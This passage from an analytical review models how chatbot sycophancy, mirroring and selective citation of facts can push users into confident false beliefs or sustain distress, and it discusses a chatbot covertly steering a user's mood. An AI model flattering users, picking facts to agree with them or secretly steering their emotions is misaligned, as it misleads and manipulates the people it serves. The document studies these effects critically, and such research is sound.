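Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose an "amplification spiral" in which three chatbot behaviours combine. The chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure (linguistic alignment), produces new material from the user's own ideas and history (hyperpersonalised generation), and agrees with the user (sycophancy). Hyperpersonalised generation can give the user new things to believe, which agreement alone does not. In a case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt.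 It agreed that the receipt needed analysis, and then produced references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

Augustin and colleagues call the spiral a hypothesis. Separate studies support each of the three habits, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way, and no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused a delusion. Augustin and colleagues also distinguish cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from cases in which new beliefs appear in a previously healthy person, and expect the two to develop differently. Neither verbal account specifies how strong the mutual influence must be before a belief escalates, or where the escalation would stop, so answering those questions requires a quantitative model.

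### A rational user and a flattering bot

Chandra and colleagues asked whether flattery could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and she starts undecided. Each round of her conversation with a bot has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the claims, choosing at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% confident in the false claim, she voices it seven times out of ten.
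2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever statement most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not the statement is true.
4. The user revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the next round begins.

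The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The researchers varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim. The bot is not programmed to steer the user toward either claim, so any confident error arises from the exchange itself.

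A naive user, who does not know that the bot can flatter, treats a fact favouring the false claim as 1.5 times likelier if that claim is true than if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each reply giving such a fact raises her odds on the false claim by half. The first raises her belief in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She crosses the 99% line once she has heard twelve more replies for the false claim than against it.

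The researchers compared several bots and two kinds of user. One, the warned user, knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic, and she estimates that rate during the conversation.

| Bot | Naive user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Spirals very rare | Spirals very rare |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | Rises with the sycophancy rate, to 50% at a rate of 1 | Much lower; above the impartial bot at rates of 0.1 to 0.5, falling from 0.6 |
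| Hallucinating at random | Spirals occur, but fewer than with the sycophantic bot at every rate | Generally fewer than with the sycophantic bot, except at rates of 0.8 and above |
| Sycophantic, restricted to facts | Lower than with invention, but still rises with the rate | Lower than for naive users; above the impartial bot from a rate of 0.2 |

The bot that hallucinates at random is the most useful comparison for a study of feedback, because it can make as many false statements as the sycophantic bot, but they do not depend on what the user has just said. In a random-walk calculation with the published settings, a bot that always hallucinated would take a naive user past 99% in about 23% of conversations, compared with 50% for a bot that always flattered. In this model, then, bad information alone causes much of the damage, and feedback roughly doubles it at the highest setting.

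The model also contains a tipping point, though Chandra and colleagues present their results as rates. Honest replies push the user towards the truth by a steady average amount. Sycophantic replies push her towards whichever claim she voices more often, and this push grows with her confidence. If half the replies are sycophantic, the two pushes balance when she is 60% confident in the false claim. Below that level she tends to drift towards the truth, and above it towards the error. The balance point is only 52.5% at a sycophancy rate of 0.8, and 90% at a rate of 0.2. At rates below one in six there is no balance point, so even a user who is nearly certain of the false claim tends to recover.

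Yet even at a rate of 0.1, the researchers found more spirals than with the impartial bot. This is partly because they count a conversation as a spiral if confidence passes 99% at any point, so the total includes users who cross that line after a run of bad luck and later come back. A brief crossing could still matter, since someone might cancel a vaccination that afternoon, but these users are not stuck above the line.

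A sycophantic bot restricted to facts misleads by choosing which ones to report. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two available facts supports it 64% of the time, and the bot can report that fact. An honest bot picking at random would report a fact that supports the false claim 40% of the time. Choosing between only two facts is therefore enough to make the reported evidence favour the false claim more often than the truth.

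Warning the user damps the feedback loop, because she learns to discount the replies. Warnings work best against the crudest flattery, since she soon notices when a bot always agrees. For a warned user, the bot restricted to facts was more dangerous than the bots that could make things up, and Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective truth is harder for her to detect. They point out that two men in well-known cases kept spiralling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

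They also argue that a perfect reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the ideal user hears only from the bot, never forgets a message and never leaves. In terms of the two-equation model, her carry-over is 1, which removes the damping that forgetting provides. A worse reasoner who half forgets yesterday's chat, or who asks a pharmacist, might be safer.

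### A short test with people

A related model has been tested in an experiment with real users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who settles on a hypothesis and a chatbot that supplies examples chosen to fit it. If the user treats the examples as a fair sample, she becomes more confident, although they contain no new information about the world. Across a large group of such users, however, the average belief does not change. Each user becomes surer of the hypothesis she started with, but these changes cancel out, so a survey that tracked only the average would miss the effect.

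In the experiment, each of 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence, then received two more sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% with a version told to confirm their guesses and 29.5% when the chatbot drew its sequences from a list fixed in advance. The fixed list breaks the feedback loop for participants, as random hallucination does in the simulation. Breaking the loop helped a great deal here, since the sequences were also true examples of the rule. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence about as much as the version told to confirm guesses.

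This is good evidence that people fail to correct for examples picked to suit them. It is almost no evidence of a tipping point, because the task had three rounds, took about five minutes and involved a rule nobody had a stake in. The comparison of confidence is also less reliable because 16% of participants with the fixed list dropped out before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot.

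It is also uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are in the sense the simulation needs. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate 50 to 70%, based on tests with medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths say the same tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. A chatbot that gives way on a disputed answer may not choose every fact to please the user.

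### Echo, flattery and two resting states

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) centres its model on the tipping point. It measures belief by the log-odds H, the natural logarithm of the user's odds on the false view. The user is undecided when H is 0, 73% confident in the false view when H is 1, and 73% confident in the true view when H is −1.

Two forces act on H. Without a chatbot, the user wavers between the views, at a rate r₁ towards the false one and r₂ towards the true one, which pulls extreme beliefs back. The chatbot pushes the other way by *a* times H. The gain *a* is how strongly the bot echoes the user's belief multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. If either is zero, there is no loop. A strongly echoing bot with a user who cares little for flattery can have the same gain as a mildly echoing bot with a user who loves it.

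When the two rates are equal, at r, the model is:

dH/dt = a·H − 2r·sinh H

The left side is the speed at which belief changes. The function sinh H, or (e^H − e^−H)/2, is almost equal to H when H is small and grows exponentially when H is large. Near the undecided point, the right side is therefore approximately (a − 2r)·H, which puts the tipping point at a = 2r. When a is below this value, the user's own scepticism is strong enough to return belief to neutral. Above it, any lean grows until the sinh H term, which increases faster than H, stops it.

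If r = 0.5, the tipping point is at a = 1. At a = 0.8, every belief fades to neutral, though small leans take five times as long to fade as they would without the chatbot. At a = 1.5, the neutral point is unstable, and belief settles at H = 1.62 or −1.62, the nonzero solutions of 1.5·H = sinh H. The user ends up about 83% confident in one view or the other. Someone who starts at 51% confidence in the false view ends at about 83%, while someone who starts at 49% ends at about 17%.

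| Gain *a* (with r = 0.5) | Resting states, as confidence in the false view |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 26% or 74% |
| 1.5 | 17% or 83% |
| 2.0 | 10% or 90% |
| 10.8 | 1% or 99% |

The last row shows where the two models differ. The gain must be nearly eleven times its threshold to hold a user at 99% confidence, the level Chandra and colleagues treat as catastrophic. Just past the tipping point, this model predicts a firm opinion, not a delusion. The ideal Bayesian user can grow more certain without limit because nothing pulls her back, whereas the wavering user's scepticism grows as belief becomes extreme. Experiments are needed to determine which model describes people better, and neither paper reports any.

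Ghosh and colleagues propose a practical check that uses this dependence on the starting point. An undecided user can open several separate chats, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the bot supplies evidence for opposite conclusions, it may be following the user instead of the facts.

Their treatment of sources is also useful. Suppose the bot cites real documents but picks ones that agree with the user, and the user gives these citations some weight. The evidence is then proportional to H, so it adds to the gain. A loop with a = 0.8 would settle, but cherry-picked citations that add 0.4 raise the total to 1.2, which is past the tipping point. Asking a sycophantic chatbot for references may therefore make matters worse, which agrees with what Chandra and colleagues found for their fact-restricted bot.

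The models disagree about whether warning users about flattery protects them. Ghosh and colleagues assume that an informed user has almost no taste for flattery, so in their model the gain is close to zero and she is safe. Chandra and colleagues worked out what a warned user would infer from the bot's replies, and found that she remained at some risk. Their answer is better supported, because a user who knows about flattery may still like it.

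### Why the way back can be harder

In a system with several resting states, undoing the cause of a change may not undo the change, a property called hysteresis. *Major depressive disorder and bistability in an HPA-CNS toggle switch* gives an example, using a model of depression based on stress hormones. When stress rises past a threshold, the modelled person moves from a healthy state to a depressed one. To reverse this, stress must fall below its usual level and stay there for weeks, because feedback within the depressed state helps to sustain it. The paper suggests that hysteresis may explain why about 30% of depressed patients with Cushing's disease, which raises the stress hormone cortisol, remain depressed after treatment has lowered their cortisol.

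In the symmetric belief model, lowering the gain does eventually work. A cut from 1.5 to 1.2 leaves the user at 74%, but once the gain is below 1 the false belief fades to neutral. Most people, however, do not lean equally towards a truth and a delusion. With unequal rates the equation becomes:

dH/dt = a·H + r₁·(1 + e^−H) − r₂·(1 + e^H)

Let r₁ be 0.4 and r₂ be 0.6, so that the user on her own would settle at 40% confidence in the false view. With a chatbot whose gain is 2, the resting states are at 7% and 84%, and the dividing line between them is at 61%. A user who arrives undecided drifts to 7%, so a developer who tested the chatbot only on undecided users would find it harmless, or even helpful. But if a sleepless week or a persuasive video has already raised the same user's confidence above 61%, the same chatbot raises it to 84% and keeps it there.

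Suppose the developer cuts the gain from 2 to 1.7. The user whose belief reached 84% comes down only to 75%. If the gain falls below about 1.68, the false resting state disappears and her belief falls to the true view, at about 9%. A developer who stopped just above that value might conclude that reducing sycophancy does nothing for people who are already convinced, even though a slightly larger cut would have corrected her belief. At these settings the chatbot can sustain a false belief that it could not have started by itself, which resembles the cases Augustin and colleagues describe in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness.

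Outside evidence has a similar effect. If the symmetric user has a gain of 1.5 and is undecided, any constant push towards the truth is enough to move her to the true side. If she is already 83% confident in the false belief, a push of 0.30 lowers her confidence only to 76%, but a push of 0.33 removes the false resting state, and her belief crosses to the true side and stays there after the push stops. With a gain of 2, the push has to reach 0.90. A relative who argues patiently and sees little change may be close to succeeding or far from it, and could not tell which from the user's stated confidence.

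Other people can help in a second way. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, each simulated user also moves towards the beliefs of the people around them, a few of whom learn the truth and hold to it. This pull is proportional to the gap between their beliefs and the user's, so it subtracts from the chatbot's gain. If the symmetric user at 83% has one steady friend with no opinion on the matter and a pull of 0.6, the total gain drops from 1.5 to 0.9 and the false belief fades. The friend doesn't have to argue with her, as long as the friend's own view doesn't drift along with hers. This is a precise version of the worry about isolation in Dohnány and colleagues' account.

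In their network results, Ghosh and colleagues derive the moment when a society tips out of a shared delusion. They state that this tipping point exists only if a certain ratio is at least 1. With the settings listed for their main illustration, the ratio cannot exceed 0.89, so by their own condition the recovery it shows is gradual rather than sudden.

### How much of this is a quarrel with control theory

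Control engineers have their own reasons for giving up straight lines. In the classic linear model of opinion, each person repeatedly averages their view with other people's. Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, object that the people furthest apart then attract each other most strongly, and that a group can end only in agreement. Their remedy is saturation, so that the influence of other people's opinions levels off. For two parties who share the same opinion x, the model reduces to:

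dx/dt = −d·x + u·S((α + γ)·x)

Here *d* is resistance to changing one's mind, *u* is attention to what the other party expresses, and α and γ are the weights on one's own opinion and on the other's. The function S is almost linear around zero and flattens farther out. The neutral opinion becomes unstable when u·(α + γ)/d exceeds 1. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) gives the corresponding threshold for a network of any size, and that threshold also depends on who is connected to whom.

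That ratio is a loop gain. The model of Ghosh and colleagues also has a loop gain, equal to a/2r at the neutral point, and its threshold is again 1. Their chatbot responds in proportion, and the nonlinearity comes instead from the user's scepticism, which steepens, but the effect is much the same. The earlier example with a mirroring strength of 1.4, in which distress levelled off at 15 units once the chatbot's tone reached its ceiling, was also a model of this kind. If the chatbot's tone also has a limit on the cheerful side, a user who starts slightly better than usual levels off at 15 units in the other direction.

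The objection is more to the assumption that the loop gain is the same at every level of belief than to feedback analysis itself. In the symmetric belief model with a = 1.5, the loop gain is 1.5 for an undecided user but about 0.57 for a user at 83% belief, because scepticism resists further change more strongly by then. The gain above 1 explains why the user left the neutral point, and the gain below 1 explains why she stays near 83%. A researcher who measured only the gain at 83% would correctly report a stable, well-damped loop, even though it stabilises a false belief.

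The small-gain theorem still applies. For the user with r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, it rules out a second resting state if the gain is below 0.98, whatever she already believes. This bound is conservative, because the false state already disappears when the gain falls to 1.68. The linear analysis cannot provide the dividing line at 61% or the size of the push needed to free someone who has crossed it.

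Neither belief model has been fitted to people. Chandra and colleagues chose their settings for plausibility, describe them as arbitrary, and report that the overall pattern holds under other choices. In the other model, half of the gain comes from the taste for flattery, which nobody has a scale to measure. *The Dynamics of Delusion* does fit a model to real chat logs, but it was not designed to look for several resting states. A single number for confidence in a fixed claim also leaves out the growth of new content that Augustin and colleagues emphasise, as when a receipt becomes evidence of a conspiracy.

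Both models concern belief, which does not determine mood, since people can be calm while deluded or miserable while realistic. Tipping points in mood are plausible for other reasons. *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) models depression as a network of symptoms that cause one another; for example, poor sleep causes fatigue. Under stress, networks with strong links were more likely to end up in a depressed state, while those with weak links tended to recover. A chatbot could in principle strengthen or weaken these links, but the model does not include one.

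Detecting a tipping point in mood data is harder than proposing one. If users' moods cluster at two levels with few in between, two resting states would explain the pattern. But *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system*, which looked for such clusters in depressed patients, warns that a single resting state that responds sharply near a threshold could also produce them. A stronger test is to raise the suspected cause, such as mirroring, in small steps and then lower it, giving mood enough time to settle at each step. If a user's mood worsens at one level of mirroring and recovers only at a much lower one, there are two resting states. If it worsens and recovers at the same level, one resting state is enough to explain the data.

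## The case that control theory does not fit people

The linear loop and the belief models both assume that something measurable passes between user and chatbot, and that its strength stays steady long enough to estimate. Research on human emotion gives reasons to doubt every part of this assumption. Some objections only make numbers such as the stability margin unreliable, while others would mean that control theory has nothing to describe.

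### Which quantity goes round the loop

The two-equation model treats distress as a single number, *u*, but psychologists have no such number. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues pooled 15 studies in which 1,777 people repeatedly rated their feelings in daily life. Across people, average positive and negative feeling correlated at only −0.39, so either one accounts for about 15% of the differences in the other, and someone can be both more anxious and more cheerful than most people.

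Other measures can diverge from what people feel too. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, note that exercise, smoking and medication strongly affect heart rate and skin conductance, which may not follow symptoms closely. Two people who rate their anger 80 out of 100 may mean different things, and one person may come to use the scale differently during a long study. Clinicians disagree more often than they agree about whether a given person is depressed, according to *Using Network Theory to Predict Depression Onset*, a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website. A user in despair can also write "I'm fine" to a chatbot, so chat text may not match the user's emotional state.

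A feedback loop doesn't need to carry the same quantity all the way round, however. In a heating system, temperature becomes an electrical signal, then a flow of gas, then heat. The loop gain is the ratio of the change that comes back to the change that went in, so the units cancel. If a researcher doubles the scale for distress, *s* doubles, *m* halves and their product stays the same. But each conversion must be consistent. When a user is upset but writes "I'm fine", her text no longer reflects her mood, and a chatbot that reads only text can neither amplify nor damp what she leaves out.

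Measurement error is a bigger problem because it can make a loop that is close to instability look well damped. Suppose the true persistence is 0.96, so that distress halves in 17 turns, but random error makes up 30% of the variation in the distress scores. A researcher who correlates each score with the next will find about 0.67 (0.96 × 0.7), which implies that distress halves in less than two turns. Random error lowers the correlation between scores two turns apart by the same factor, to 0.645, so a partial remedy is to divide that by the one-turn correlation, which gives 0.96 again. This fails if the errors persist, for instance when software wrongly scores several sarcastic messages in a row.

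A stability margin calculated from sentiment scores doesn't carry over to felt mood. This objection limits how the margin can be interpreted, but it doesn't rule out a consistent feedback loop in any one measure of emotion.

### Two users with the same record

Suppose a researcher has an error-free record of a user talking with the example chatbot, whose tone is always 0.8 times the user's distress. The record shows distress shrinking to 84% of its previous level each turn. In the model this is r + s·m, so the researcher knows that r + 0.8·s = 0.84, which is one equation with two unknowns. Two very different users fit it:

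| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Distress that carries over by itself, *r* | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity to the chatbot's tone, *s* | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distress after a shock of 10 | 8.4, 7.1, 5.9 | 8.4, 7.1, 5.9 |
| Chatbot's tone at those turns | 6.7, 5.6, 4.7 | 6.7, 5.6, 4.7 |
| Half-life if the chatbot ignored mood | 1.4 turns | 4.0 turns |

The chatbot prolongs A's distress and has no effect on B. A longer record would not distinguish A from B, because the chatbot's tone always moves in step with the user's distress. Measuring the chatbot's mirroring in scripted tests would not help either, since the researcher already knows that *m* is 0.8.

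Engineers call this the problem of closed-loop identification. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out when a system's parts can be recovered if the feedback is linear and noise-free and there is no outside signal. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on electricity networks, reports that identification is not feasible when there is no outside signal and the feedback is a constant multiple. This result applies to A and B.

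This problem is less severe with real chatbots because their feedback is more complicated. A chatbot rereads the whole conversation, so its tone also depends on the message before last. If a user is sensitive to tone, that older message would then affect her next one. But users also remember their own earlier messages, which could produce the same effect.

Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so their tone varies by accident. Whether this variation is enough to estimate *s* depends on its size. Suppose a user's distress moves by about 5 units a turn for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the chatbot's tone varies by 1 unit, estimating *s* with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,500 turns. If it varies by 3 units, the estimate takes about 280. Variation that looks accidental may also have a hidden cause that affects the user directly. If the user mentions a funeral in neutral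 words, the chatbot may turn sombre and the user may feel worse at the next turn, but the funeral could explain both changes.

The best answer to this objection is to vary the chatbot's tone at random. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) gives examples in which adding outside signals at certain points makes it possible to identify every part of a feedback network. A program could toss a coin before each reply and make it 2 units warmer or 2 units colder than it would otherwise have been. At the next turn, user A's distress would differ by 1.2 units on average between the two kinds of reply, and user B's would not differ. The signal has to be added in the right place because, as the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes, its location affects the properties of the estimated model. If the researcher instead upset users at random with sad film clips, the researcher could learn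 how the chatbot responds and how fast the distress fades, but that speed would again be 0.84 for both users.

Sending colder replies to distressed people is hard to justify, so a researcher could compare ordinary replies only with warmer ones. That is enough to estimate *s* if the response is linear, but it will underestimate the danger if people react more strongly to coldness than to warmth, as the model of married couples allows. *Computer Enabled Neuroplasticity Treatment*, a trial of brain-training for adults with attention deficits, makes the general point that ethical trials need informed consent, so volunteers may respond differently from the wider population. Participants who know the chatbot's tone is set at random may take it less seriously. A careful trial would also exclude people in crisis, whose loop gain matters most.

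Developers change the tone of their chatbots anyway, and a trial like the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update could also compare how long users' distress lasts. Small random changes towards warmth, with consent and a rule for stopping early, seem defensible to us, and we would learn more from them than from a much larger collection of logs. Until someone runs such trials, a conversation in which both sides grow gloomier is weak evidence of a loop. The dispute over whether chatbots influence deluded users at all depends partly on this problem.

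### People change, and so do chatbots

Even a good estimate may not last. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued in the 1970s that his field should count as history because its findings change over time. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* recounts his argument and a reply from Barry Schlenker, who thought Gergen's view was too pessimistic and based on misconceptions about science.

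For a chatbot user, the change could happen within a day. A user's *r* might be 0.6 when she is rested and 0.8 when she is awake at two in the morning. With the example chatbot, her persistence is then 0.84 by day and 1.04 at night. If she writes three-quarters of her messages by day, her average persistence is 0.89, which describes a stable loop. But a conversation of 60 turns at night would multiply any distress by about ten unless saturation stopped it. Users also learn what a chatbot tends to say and grow bored or attached, and the company may replace the model.

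Engineers handle changing machines with adaptive control, re-estimating the system while it runs and adjusting the controller to match. In the textbook *Adaptive Control*, the estimation step assumes that the controller stays constant while the system is being estimated. A chatbot fits this assumption poorly because its behaviour shifts as the conversation gets longer.

There is also too little data. If the true persistence is 0.96, an estimate from 50 turns has a standard error of about 0.04, so a researcher cannot tell a loop that settles from one that runs away. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes nearly 800 turns. The American students in the memory study by Jain and colleagues averaged 90 queries in two weeks. At that rate, collecting 800 turns would take four months, by which time both the user and the model may have changed.

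Change that follows a rule is less of a problem, because a model can include the rule. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the warned user changes with every reply as she learns how far to trust the bot, but the researchers could still calculate her risk. Changes in the chatbot are also easier to track, because a developer can repeat a scripted test after each update. But it becomes impractical to recalculate one person's stability margin as she types.

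### Averages that describe nobody

If researchers publish one stability margin for users in general instead of one for each individual, it can miss users whose loops are unstable. Suppose nine users in ten have r = 0.6 and the tenth has r = 0.8. The average is 0.62, which gives a loop gain of 0.63 with the example chatbot and appears stable, but the tenth user's loop gain is 1.2, which is unstable.

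Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used six datasets in which people had repeatedly recorded their moods or worn heart monitors. They compared patterns across people at one moment with patterns within each person over time. The averages were somewhat similar, but the spread around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. A group result applies to each member only if the members are alike and each person's average and variability stay constant over time.

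A relationship found across people can even reverse within each person. Fisher and colleagues give the example of typing, where faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones, although each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites their data on fear and avoidance, which always rose together across people but were unrelated in some individuals. A few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. Chat logs could easily mislead researchers in the same way. If chatbots answer distressed users more gently, gentle replies will be correlated with high distress across users, even if they lower every user's distress.

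The remedy is to study each person under several conditions. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* describes designs that expose the same people to the experimental and control conditions at different times. A chatbot can alternate between two levels of mirroring more easily than most laboratories can alternate treatments. Such a study would show the share of users whose loop gain exceeds 1, which an average across users conceals.

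Dejonckheere and colleagues raise a different challenge by asking whether the dynamics of emotion matter once we know its level. They compared 16 measures of feelings over time, including autocorrelation, the degree to which each rating resembles the one before. Psychologists also call this emotional inertia, and it corresponds to persistence in the loop model. Alone, autocorrelation explained at most 3% of the differences between people in depressive symptoms, borderline symptoms or life satisfaction. Once the researchers allowed for each person's average feelings and how much they varied, no other measure added more than 2%. The published version, *Complex affect dynamics add limited information to the prediction of psychological well-being* (2019), concludes that conventional research cannot currently show an independent link between emotional dynamics and well-being.

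A defender of the theory can answer that persistence itself affects the average and variation of mood. In the loop model, raising persistence from 0.6 to 0.84 makes a user's mood swings about 47% wider, and with a gloomy chatbot it also worsens the resting level, so controlling for both removes much of the effect of persistence. The mathematics is correct, but the data give the argument little support. Averages and variation together explained at most 8% of the differences in autocorrelation, which suggests that how widely people's moods swing depends mainly on other things.

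A better defence is that participants in such studies rate their moods hours or a day apart. At a persistence of 0.84 per turn, less than 1% of a shock remains after 30 turns, so a loop within a conversation could be strong and still have no visible effect on that evening's rating. The study also measured well-being alongside mood, so it did not test forecasting. The finding is also disputed. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* links higher inertia to lower well-being after controlling for differences in emotional context, and Lapate and Heller, in *Context matters for affective chronometry*, object that the original analysis neglected context.

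### Slowing recovery as a warning

Critical slowing down may offer a way around the identification problem, because a researcher could watch for it without knowing *r* or *s*. As persistence approaches 1, people should take longer to recover from each upset, so the autocorrelation and variance of their distress should both rise before the loop becomes unstable. At persistence levels of 0.6, 0.84 and 0.96, the variance of a user's distress is 1.6, 3.4 and 12.8 times the variance of the shocks that disturb it. However, the signal would not show whether changing the chatbot would help.

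Psychologists have looked for these early warning signals before changes in mental health. Helmich and colleagues reviewed nine studies. Five included enough people with and without a marked change in symptoms to calculate both a hit rate (the share of changes that followed a signal) and a false-alarm rate (the share of people without a change who showed the signal anyway).

| Participants | Autocorrelation: hits / false alarms | Variance: hits / false alarms |
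|---|---|---|
| 122 at-risk young adults | 24–30% / 24–30% | 30–38% / 33–40% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36% / 16–25% | 15–38% / 28–33% |
| 42 adults in remission from depression | 0% / 0% | not tested |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 37–42% / 6–22% | 26–37% / 6–11% |
| 41 adults with depression, watched for improvement | 44% / 27% | 11% / 12% |

(Two of the studies also tried a second method of measuring autocorrelation, which rarely raised an alarm at all.)

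For the at-risk young adults, a signal was about as likely without a change as before one, so it did not help predict a change. The preregistered report on that group, *Anticipating Transitions in Mental Health in At-Risk Youths* (2022), could not confirm that the signals are useful. The best results come from people who were stopping antidepressants. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* analysed 37 of them, who rated their feelings five times a day for four months. Signals preceded a recurrence in 32.9% of cases on average across different versions of the analysis. Variance rose more in those who relapsed than in those who stayed well, but autocorrelation, the more direct measure of slow recovery, did not.

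Data from phones and wristbands have not reliably predicted relapse. *Risk Ahead* used wrist-worn activity monitors and found at least one warning signal in 8 of 16 people whose depression returned. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) reported on 29 patients whose phones recorded their activity, calls and sleep for a year, during which 22 of them had 50 episodes. No measure met the researchers' target of detecting at least half the episodes with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. The variance of daily steps fell before mania, although the theory predicts that it should rise.

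A warning system that flags 40% of users who are about to relapse and 25% of those who are not would mostly raise false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 users were about to relapse, it would flag 20 of them and about 238 of the others, so roughly one alarm in 13 would be correct.

Defenders of the theory blame the studies. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, show that early warning signals depend on three conditions: the person must start from a single resting state rather than a cycle, the measurements must come shortly before the change, and they must track the feelings that are becoming unstable. Many clinical studies violate at least one condition. The criticism is fair, but it narrows the theory's use, because nobody can check all three conditions in advance for a stranger on a chat service.

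Helmich and colleagues add that some changes should give no warning even in theory. A bereavement can push someone out of a stable state that has not weakened. In the belief model, a sleepless week could do the same by carrying the user past the 61% dividing line. A sudden change in the system itself can also come without warning. If an update raised a chatbot's mirroring from 0.8 to 1.4 overnight, persistence would jump from 0.84 to 1.02, skipping the range in which slow recovery would give a warning.

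Results in other fields are also mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which searched the logs of an online mathematics platform for signals before students quit, describes these signals as consistent across ecology, climate science and medicine. But Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems that found them before only 13% of transitions.

Simpler measures have done better. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* tracked how restless people felt and raised an alarm when the level rose above their usual range. It caught 68% to 73% of recurrences, depending on the analysis, and gave false alarms for 26% of people who stayed well. About two-thirds of the correct warnings came more than a month ahead. In simulations, *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for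 context* allowed for weekends and daily events, which brought true alarms forward by up to 16 observations without making false ones earlier. In February 2026, epocrates' *Wearable data on sleep rhythms may warn of impending depression relapse* summarised a study of 93 adults in which irregular sleep and a flatter daily rhythm were associated with about twice the risk of relapse. These warnings are useful, but they track symptoms and habits and don't measure how close anyone is to a tipping point.

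The WARN-D project in Leiden is running a larger test of early warning signals, among other predictors of depression, using data from young adults it followed for two years. In January 2026 it opened the data on about 1,750 of them to outside teams, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Machine-learning competition on forecasting depression in young adults* (2026). Leenaerts wrote after the first phase, in *A contestant's view on the WARN-D machine learning competition*, that the results were not yet public. On the evidence so far, slowing recovery cannot be used to gauge an individual's stability margin.

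### Who chooses the target

Just as someone has to set the temperature on a thermostat, someone has to choose the level of distress that a chatbot should keep a user near. The user, the company and a clinician may choose differently. The company, for example, might prefer whatever mood keeps people chatting. Clinical scales don't resolve this disagreement because, as Helmich and colleagues note, patients do not always recognise the improvement that a score shows.

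Distress is not always a fault, either. Dejonckheere and colleagues describe emotions as alerting people to threats and opportunities and preparing them to respond. A tenant whose landlord is cheating her has a reason to stay angry until she gets her money back. For the example user, the calming chatbot with m = −0.5 reduces the lasting effect of an ongoing problem by 27%. If the tenant talks to this chatbot, the landlord is a disturbance in the equations and the drop in her anger counts as good performance, even if she then lets the matter go.

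The evidence on healthy emotion does not favour constant calm as a target. *Mixed Emotional Experience Is Associated with and Precedes Improvements in Psychological Well-Being* found that people in psychotherapy tended to improve after they began to feel happy and sad at the same time. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, a review, reports that people who can both show and hold back their feelings tend to be more satisfied with life. The studies behind that link surveyed people only once, and in one of them the link held for European American students but not for Asian American or Latinx students, so a target suited to one group might not suit another.

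Treating a person as the thing controlled raises a deeper moral worry. An engineer does not ask a boiler's permission or owe it reasons. A chatbot that adjusts its tone until a user calms down may work equally well whether or not her complaint is justified, and she may never learn that it was steering her.

Two replies answer part of the objection. First, stability analysis does not require anyone to steer, as the model of married couples showed. Second, the user need not be the part under control. In the models of pilots, the person controls the machine. Similarly, a user could tell a chatbot whether she wants to calm down, argue or rant, and change her mind later. A developer could also limit the chatbot's mirroring without trying to control the user's mood. This still assumes that runaway distress is bad, but that judgement is far easier to defend than one about how sad a widow should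 be.

### Working without exact numbers

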